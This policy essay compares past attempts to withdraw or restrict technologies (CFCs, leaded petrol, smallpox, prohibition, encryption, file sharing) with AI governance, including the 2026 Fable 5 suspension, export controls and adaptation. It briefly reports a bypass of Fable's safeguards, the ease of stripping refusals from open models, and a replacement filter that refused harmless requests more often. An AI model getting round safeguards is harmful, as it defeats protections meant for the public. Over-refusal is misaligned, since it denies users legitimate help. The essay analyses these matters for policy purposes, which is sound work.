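Leaded petrol took much longer to remove, although there was a warning almost at once. Companies began adding tetraethyllead, a lead compound that improves engine performance, in the early 1920s. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* reports that in 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in the United States died and dozens were hospitalised after suffering convulsions. Staff called the place the "looney gas building", according to Africanews (2021). Even so, almost all petrol sold worldwide contained lead until the 1970s.

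Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies, describes how the industry defended leaded petrol. DuPont, working through General Motors, promoted a high-compression engine that ran only on leaded petrol. By the mid-1950s leaded petrol dominated the American market, and its unleaded rival, Blue Sunoco, eventually disappeared. For about four decades the industry also paid for much of the research into leaded petrol's safety. The inventors of the additive later developed CFCs in the same laboratory.

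The position changed in the 1970s, when American carmakers began to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol. Evidence that lead harmed children's brains strengthened the case for a ban. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) says most rich countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s. That date is too early for several of them, since the United States completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996 and the European Union in 2000.

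In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. UNEP then brought governments, companies and campaigners together to give technical advice, upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from fuel dealers and lead producers. In Ghana, public tests that found high levels of lead in people's blood strengthened the government's resolve. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol by 2006. Most of the Asia-Pacific region had stopped by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling it by 2016. Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

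No treaty forced these countries to ban leaded petrol, and they hardly needed one. Most of the harm falls on people who live near the traffic, so a country benefits from a ban whatever its neighbours do, and gains no advantage over them by continuing to use leaded petrol. The main obstacles were the cost of converting refineries and the influence of sellers. Leaded petrol is therefore a poor guide to whether rival governments would give up something they believe makes them stronger.

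### Smallpox

Smallpox infected about 50 million people a year in the 1950s. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate it, as the Soviet Union had proposed, but made little progress. In 1966 its members debated a ten-year plan for three days and approved it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Many doubted eradication was possible, and campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had already failed or were failing.

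The plan combined mass vaccination with a method called surveillance and containment. Every clinic was to report its number of smallpox cases each week, even if there were none. When a case appeared, a team of two or three people isolated the patient, vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more cases. This left nobody near the patient to be infected, even where immunity in the wider population was below the herd immunity threshold.

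The epidemiologist D. A. Henderson, who ran the campaign, thought the vaccine mattered even more than this method. Henderson and Klepac (2013) explain in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that a freeze-dried version could survive for more than a month at 37°C, so teams could carry it without refrigeration. But perhaps 80% of the vaccine meant for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard, and it took until 1973 for all of it to meet the standard. A new forked needle needed only a quarter of the usual dose, and after 15 minutes of training a vaccinator could use it on 500 people a day. Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine before they had set up surveillance and containment.

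In India, reports of smallpox reached the teams too late, so 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually individual houses. They found the country's last case little more than 18 months after the first search. The final outbreaks were in Somalia, where officials recorded 3,255 cases in 1976 and 1977. *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia's Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977* (Khan, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that field staff there increased from 381 to 3,301 between March and June 1977. The authorities also paid a reward to the first person who reported an outbreak.

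The last natural case of smallpox, in October 1977, was a hospital cook in the town of Merca. *The world's last endemic case of smallpox* (Deria, Jezek and colleagues, 1980) reports that he had spent no more than 15 minutes with two patients, and that the staff who traced their contacts missed him. Health workers discovered the mistake from his rash and isolated him before he infected anybody else.

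Few other diseases would have allowed such a recovery. In *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, Meyer, Ehmann and Smith (2020) list the features that made eradication possible. The virus infects only humans, so it couldn't return from an animal host, and it doesn't lie dormant in people who have recovered. Patients are easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine gives lasting protection. Polio lacks several of these features. Many infected people have no symptoms, the virus has circulated undetected for up to five years, and the oral vaccine is sensitive to heat and requires several doses. The polio campaign missed its original target of 2000, and by 2013 its managers had extended the deadline five times.

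The smallpox virus still exists. By the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two laboratories, one American and one Soviet. WHO's members set 1999 as the date for destroying them, but both countries kept their stocks. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list an inspection of the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and of the American one in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) found nothing at the American laboratory that needed immediate correction.

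Nobody can be certain that those are the only stocks. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* describes how staff clearing out a US government storeroom found forgotten vials from the 1950s. Even destroying every vial would no longer rule out the virus's return, because its genetic sequence is public. In 2018 scientists announced that they had recreated the related horsepox virus from purchased DNA fragments. Eradication did not remove the ability to make the smallpox virus, and this limit matters even more for goods that are pure information.

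### Alcohol prohibition

From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. No reliable sales figures exist for those years, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental health and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60 to 70% within several years and was about the same just after the ban ended.

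If those figures are right, Americans still drank about a third less in the later years of the ban than before it. That would be a success for many health policies, though it falls far short of withdrawing alcohol. The estimate is uncertain, partly because heavy drinking can take years to kill someone. Miron (1999) later concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. One possible reason is that illegal sellers avoid taxes and regulations, which can keep their costs low.

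The ban also changed what people drank. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites figures showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700%, while that of spirits rose by only 270%. Spirits were easier to hide because they held more alcohol in less space. A ban on large AI models could similarly make small, efficient models more attractive, since people could run them on hardware that inspectors would overlook.

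### The conditions for withdrawal, applied to AI

| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Smallpox | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Arrived within a few years | Unleaded petrol | None needed | None that most drinkers accepted |
| Producers | A few large firms | Few additive makers, many refineries | None | Anyone with sugar and yeast |
| Detection | Air samples | Fuel tests | Visible rash | Difficult |
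| Gain from defecting | Modest | Little for a country | None | Large |
| Time taken | 1987 to 2010 for CFCs | 1970s to 2021 | 1967 to 1977 | Repealed after 13 years |

If the aim is only to stop the next frontier model, most businesses would have a fairly good substitute, because they could go on using current models, much as drivers could switch to unleaded petrol. But a government that wants the world's most capable model has no substitute for it. If an open-weight model proved dangerous, a hosted model could replace it for people who just want answers. It wouldn't satisfy those who chose the open model for its privacy or independence, and criminals would have good reason to keep using the open model.

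New models are also easier to control because the chips they need come from few producers. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories worldwide make the processors for advanced AI chips, fewer than the eight firms that shared the toxicity tests. But anyone who holds a model's weights can supply copies, so existing open-weight models are harder to control, much like home-made alcohol.

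Detecting violations is a bigger problem. CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where scientists in another country can measure it. Copying an AI model releases nothing that they could measure this way, and only large training sites are easy to find from outside. Buyers usually couldn't tell whether goods had been made with a forbidden model, just as they usually couldn't tell whether electronics had been cleaned with CFCs. A five-year delay in discovering a violation would also be far more dangerous for AI if one sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe.

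AI probably compares worst on the gain from defecting. Scher compares the CFC market, at around $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion. The ratio of 400 is misleading because the first figure measures sales and the second measures a company's value. Scher's own guess is that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC market. Even that difference would make defecting much more tempting than it was for CFCs, though the temptation would shrink if governments came to fear losing control of the AI they built.

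Trade limits could make countries more willing to join an agreement, as they did with South Korea, but the United States already denies China its best chips and so has less left to withhold. It could instead make joining more attractive by offering to sell chips to countries that accept inspections. Chips that can only run finished models would suit this purpose best, since they would be less useful for breaking the agreement.

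Even the successful withdrawals look slow compared with AI development. Governments needed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole just to agree on the first CFC limits, while the best open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year. A withdrawal that took a decade would mostly remove models that people had already stopped using. An AI agreement would need frequent changes, so the Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening limits within six months would be worth copying, but members could use that rule only after they had negotiated the treaty.

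### What a list of successes leaves out

These five conditions come from only four cases, which are too few to show which conditions mattered most. The cases are also a biased sample, because people who want to show that control is possible cite the Montreal Protocol and smallpox and seldom mention yaws or hookworm. Henderson counted one success among the seven global eradication campaigns launched by 2013, so smallpox alone gives a misleading impression of how often such campaigns work.

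Suppose governments had tried to withdraw 100 products and succeeded with ten, eight of which had few producers. If 45 of the 90 failures also had few producers, the success rate would be 8 out of 53 (15%) for products with few producers and 2 out of 47 (4%) for the others. Having few producers would help a lot, but most attempts to withdraw such products would still fail, which the ten successes alone would not show. Nobody has a complete list of real attempts from which to calculate these rates.

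People who argue from technologies that spread, as Suleyman does, have the opposite bias, because they leave out technologies that somebody held back. AI Impacts has tried to correct this with its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

One example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) also draws on case studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, has named other examples, including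 research into new recreational drugs.

These cases are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They can't show how often people hold back, because the project looks for cases of restraint and doesn't count the cases where people gave in to temptation. The temptation is also easy to overstate. If a government cooled the planet, most of the benefit would go to other countries, so it couldn't expect to collect trillions of dollars, whereas an AI company can charge for its model.

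It is also easier not to build something than to withdraw it. No company had customers who depended on a geoengineering system, whereas CFCs were in millions of refrigerators. A pause on stronger models mostly means not building something, so it has better precedents than recalling open-weight models. But AI companies have already spent heavily on data centres for models they haven't trained yet. A pause would leave some of that equipment underused, and its owners would probably resist, as the CFC industry did.

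## Restricting what can be copied: encryption, shared files and model weights

When factories stopped making CFCs, the amount in use began to fall as old refrigerators wore out. Files don't run out this way, because someone who gives away a copy keeps the original, and the copy works just as well. Copying also costs almost nothing. Even a model as large as Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard disk and takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection. If everyone who had a file gave a copy to one new person each day, one copy would become more than a million in 20 days. Theft is also hard to notice, because the owner still has the original. Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by checking whether any material is missing, but that method wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a model.

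A government therefore can't recall information, but it can restrict the companies that supply copies, the equipment needed to use them, and what people do with them. The United States tried some of these restrictions on encryption, and many countries tried them on copied music.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed it as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. In the early 1990s it generally let them export mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits (40 ones and zeros). Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez cracked a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser this way in eight days, using a network of spare machines. The American version used 128-bit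 keys, which would have taken 2^88 times as long to try.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that let anyone with a home computer strongly encrypt email. Somebody put it on the internet, and it soon reached other countries. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Export rules didn't cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code (the instructions programmers write) as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt a later version of the program by scanning its printed code.

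In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. Each call began with a block of data from which the police could recover the key for that call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the receiving phone checked this block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A computer could try false blocks until the phone accepted one, and the police could not recover the key from a false block. Few people bought phones with the chip, and foreign customers had little reason to want one whose keys the US government held. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

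The export rules were also challenged in court. The engineer Phil Karn got permission to export a textbook on encryption but not a floppy disk containing the same code, and a judge upheld that decision in 1996. The same year, another judge sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and ruled that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. Appeal judges agreed in May 1999, although their court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A different appeal court also ruled that source code is protected speech in April 2000.

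By then the government had largely given way. It announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules, and from January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review. Authors could publish source code online if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change, and foreign competition helped their case. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

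The encryption controls seem to have been only a partial failure, though Vermeer's study for RAND treats them as a failure overall. They never kept PGP from people who wanted it, but for most of the 1990s they kept strong encryption out of the ordinary browsers that foreigners used, because companies like Netscape and Microsoft had to obey. The controls also left a lasting security risk. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

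A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from published research, but published research alone is not enough to build a frontier model. The encryption case is therefore a fairly good precedent for already published weights, but a poor one for the ability to train new models.

### Napster and its successors

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers. The songs stayed on users' machines, but Napster's servers held the index of who had which song, so a court had something to shut down. Record companies sued within months. In February 2001, when the service had about 26 million users, an appeals court upheld most of an order against it. Napster told the trial judge that its filters stopped 99.4% of the songs it had to block. She said this wasn't enough, and the service closed in July.

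Users moved to programs such as Kazaa, LimeWire and BitTorrent, which spread the index over users' computers or left it to many separate websites. The American record industry began suing individuals in 2003 and had sued about 35,000 by the time it stopped in 2008. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% within months of the first lawsuits, though some people may have just stopped admitting it.

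Economists have measured the effects of later enforcement more carefully. In 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright holders to identify people who shared files. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the next six months, after which the effect almost vanished, probably because few cases reached court. Brett Danaher and colleagues studied the blocking of film and television piracy sites in the United Kingdom. When internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, a leading site, in 2012, its users moved to other illegal sites and used legal ones no more than before. When they blocked 19 sites in 2013, the people affected increased their use of legal sites by about 12%. Closing one supplier seems mostly to move its users elsewhere, while closing many at about the same time seems to reduce copying somewhat.

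Legal streaming probably did more to reduce piracy. Spotify, which opened in 2008, offered most popular music for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel found that it reduced piracy, although it also replaced some purchases. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by about 40% between 1999 and 2014, then recovered, mainly because of subscriptions. Illegal copies were still available, but most people no longer found them worth the trouble.

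Cheap hosted models could draw ordinary users away from open-weight ones in the same way, but price currently favours open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A better service also won't tempt someone who wants an open-weight model because hosted ones refuse their requests.

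### The LLaMA leak

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, with little effect. Within ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had got LLaMA running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had shown how to train the smallest version, for less than $600, to follow instructions. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version and use it commercially.

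The leak seems to have done little harm, mostly because LLaMA was a weak model by later standards. But Meta's rules about who could have it lasted only about a week, and a more dangerous model would have been just as easy to copy.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. Three days later US officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon.

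The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave the models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The order didn't bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models stayed available.

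Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. He cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and part of a 2018 law on emerging technologies that the department had apparently never used before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

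It is doubtful that the law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses a hosted model never receives its weights or code, and that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can reverse-engineer an ordinary program from the version that computers run, and the rules don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible for weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs, but much less clear for all remote use. He notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, because the law hadn't traditionally covered it. A lawsuit filed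 on 23 June, a week before the order ended, also challenged it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the researchers did as routine defensive work, which found some software flaws and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. The company tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. If this result is right, the suspension took away an ability that people could get elsewhere. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department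 whether open-weight models had the same capability.

The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of almost 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, and computing power for testing them.

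The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controlling published software, but Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint. After one letter, users all over the world lost access to a model within hours, and the government could then restore access one group at a time. It couldn't have done either with published weights or a model hosted in China.

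More than 80 security specialists protested the rapid shutdown, saying it deprived defenders of a tool without removing the danger. The Commerce Department had not published any standard that the models failed to meet, and its export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that no other department had needed to review the decision (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit the spread of their models. This had already affected OpenAI, which first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the government had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

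American export rules exempt software that its author has already published widely. The rules therefore mainly restrict the models that are easiest to withdraw, and have little effect on models that have spread too widely to be recalled. This gives a developer who wants to avoid an order like Lutnick's a reason to publish a model's weights.

### What governments can still restrict after release

Websites that distribute models can delete a dangerous one. Determined people will still find it, as they found LLaMA, but the British experience with online piracy suggests that fewer other people will get it if most large sites remove it together.

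Companies that run open models for customers are easier to regulate. They include Amazon and Microsoft, which would obey an order to stop. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. In July the White House favored banning particular Chinese models over a general ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

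Bans like this would miss firms that run a model on their own machines, and they would also have to deal with models built from other models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, based a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on K2.5 would be easy to avoid unless it also covered models built from it, which would require tracing where each model came from.

Hardware restricts the largest models without any ban, but only until models that run on a home computer catch up.

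Governments can also ban a particular use of a model without restricting the model itself. The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, but invented numbers can illustrate what to expect. Suppose 90% of the people who make such pictures rely on an app and 10% run a model at home. If the ban closes every app and a third of the app users learn to run a model themselves, 40% of the original users remain. That would be a great improvement, because the harm depends on how many pictures people make. The same reduction would help much less if the model could help one person create a pandemic virus, because the most determined users are the most likely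 to be among the remaining 40%.

### Measures before release

A developer has most control before it publishes the weights. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, so leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text relevant to biological weapons before training a small model. The model still performed poorly on the subject after they retrained it on 300 million tokens of such text, but it could use dangerous information included in the prompt.

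Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement. This method probably can't remove most hacking ability, because hacking depends too much on general programming skill. Knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen may be easier to leave out.

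Other Chinese developers have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. In November Alibaba launched its new flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. It may have had commercial reasons, but it made the decision a few weeks after the government proposed controlling exports of such models.

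China's commerce ministry published that proposal on 16 October. It would require a licence to export the weights and unpublished core technology of any large model that meets one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

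No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that compute. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that covers only models trained on "important data", defined as data whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft would also ban exports of some technology outright, such as AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

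The draft is much more lenient on open models than these thresholds suggest. A ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that technology already public would be exempt and that open-source projects would get automatic licences once registered. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption gives companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final. The rules were still a proposal on 3 December, though exporters already have to register. Registration would at least tell the government what a company was about to publish, while a refusal could still have an effect.

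### The case for open release

When Kimi K3 led politicians in Washington to consider restrictions in July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open-weight models. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, they argued that open models help small firms compete, let outside researchers look for faults, and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Most of the companies stood to profit from open models, though their argument may still be right.

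The June suspension supports the point about dependence. A French hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. If the hospital had held the weights of an open model on its own servers, nobody could have switched that model off. Companies also like open models because they can adapt them to their own data, a reason Airbnb gave the congressional investigators.

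The argument about security is harder to judge. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, says that openness favours defenders because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. He is chief technology officer at Mozilla, whose Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with an early version of Mythos. But Anthropic hosted that version and offered it to selected organisations. The example is good evidence for giving defenders early access, but little evidence for publishing weights, which gives attackers access at the same time. In October, CrowdStrike, a security company, said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

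Few people who worry about open models want to ban them all. Dario Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that he wanted compulsory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. This seems reasonable, because the danger of publishing a model depends on what people can already download. A model no more capable than existing open ones adds little risk and brings most of the benefits, but nobody can undo the release of a model with a new and dangerous ability.

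The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain along these lines. Leading American companies would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, competition law would let the companies cooperate against theft and distillation. Users would get open models somewhat later than they would like, but evaluators would have time to study them first. The evaluators could still miss something, and Chinese developers would not have to wait.

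## Preparing society for what cannot be stopped: vaccines and defences against AI misuse

Even after a dangerous capability has spread, governments and companies can reduce the harm it does. Researchers call this adaptation, which means making society better able to withstand a technology rather than restricting access to it. Most countries eventually dealt with COVID-19 this way. Vaccines didn't stop the virus from spreading, but they made it much less deadly.

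### Why the vaccines took less than a year

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. British regulators authorised the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome appeared. Getting from a new virus to an authorised vaccine typically takes a decade or more, according to *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*.

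Much of the work behind the COVID-19 vaccines was done before the virus appeared. In *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics*, Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian (2021) explain that developers had spent years on vaccine platforms, designs that change little from one disease to the next, so that experience with one vaccine carries over to another. Researchers studying MERS, a related virus, had also worked out how best to present its surface protein to the immune system, and Moderna, Pfizer and others used the same method. The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine on volunteers, so it could begin large trials sooner.

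Companies had little commercial reason to do this work because, as Monrad and colleagues point out, a vaccine that stops an outbreak early destroys its own market. *Which roads lead to access?* reports that the public sector paid for 77% of research into emerging infectious diseases between 2014 and 2019, and that funding rises during an outbreak and falls soon afterwards. Once the pandemic began, money was no longer the problem. One American agency alone awarded more than $10 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

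### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. That is 63% of the 31.4 million deaths their model predicted without vaccines. They fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, to estimate how easily the virus was spreading in each place at each time, apart from the effect of immunity. They then ran it again with the same rates of transmission but no vaccines. When they used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead, which many countries undercount, the estimate was 14.4 million.

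The method has the same weakness as Flaxman's estimate for lockdowns. Without vaccines, people and governments would probably have been more careful in 2021, so fewer people would have died than the model predicts. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this because nobody can say how people would have reacted. Another research group, using different assumptions and a longer period (to October 2024), estimated that vaccines averted only 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. The benefit was very large on any of these estimates, but its size is much less certain than the narrow range around 19.8 million implies.

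Direct protection of vaccinated people accounted for about 79% of the deaths averted in Watson's model. Only 38% of people in the countries studied were fully vaccinated by the end of the period, too few for herd immunity. Direct protection is encouraging for adaptation in general, because each person who got a dose benefited whether or not anyone else did.

But the doses went mostly to rich countries. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries, but 41 of those countries missed that target. Richer countries had bought much of the supply, manufacturers broke their contracts with the scheme, and some doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 600,000 more people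 would have lived if every country had reached the World Health Organization's target of 40%. That would have raised the number of deaths averted by only 3% worldwide, but more than doubled it in low-income countries.

### Adaptation to AI

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply the same strategy to AI. They compare it to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and prepare for floods. They expect restrictions on models to become less practical as training gets cheaper, because regulators would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones.

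Their framework has three kinds of measure. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by hiding staff contact details or prosecuting offenders.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by letting very few people open the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after a successful attack, for example by planting false documents among the real ones.

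The effects of these measures multiply, so if a company halves the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the damage from each success, the expected harm falls to an eighth of what it was. None of the measures has to be perfect, whereas an attempt to contain a model's weights does. But as with bans on particular uses, such a reduction is worth more against fraud than against an attack that could kill millions of people.

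Bernardi and colleagues say society has to keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and check that it works. They doubt this will happen fast enough without deliberate effort, and note that countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives a reason to expect some time to prepare. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

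She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Only a few developers can reach the frontier at any time, but any fixed capability becomes cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore thinks that trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective, but she supports delaying their spread to lengthen the buffer.

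How much a delay helps depends on when defenders start. Let L be the number of months between a capability's first appearance and the time attackers get it. If defenders start s months after the first appearance and need D months to prepare, attackers have an advantage for

s + D − L months,

or not at all if this is negative. Suppose D is 12 and L is 7, which is close to the estimated lag of open-weight models in hacking, and compare this with a delay of five more months.

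| When defenders start | Attackers' advantage if L is 7 | Attackers' advantage if L is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before the capability appears | 2 months | None |
| When it appears | 5 months | None |
| When attackers get it | 12 months | 12 months |

The extra five months do not help defenders who wait to start until an attack is possible. AI Frontiers makes a similar point about export controls, which give a country some time but do not settle how it should use that time. The table also shows that starting three months early helps defenders as much as a three-month delay, so Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as well as slower releases.

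The effect of a delay also depends on whether it applies to a model's public release or its training. If a company gives defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else, they can use it to find weaknesses while attackers still lack it. A pause on training would keep the model from both groups, but overburdened defenders could still use the time to catch up before the next model arrived.

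### The case for resilience

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, should come before non-proliferation. They think restrictions can delay proliferation by a few months at most, and that governments determined to enforce them would end up controlling open-weight models, ordinary access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Such a policy would also depend on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on restrictions and neglected its defences would suffer more damage.

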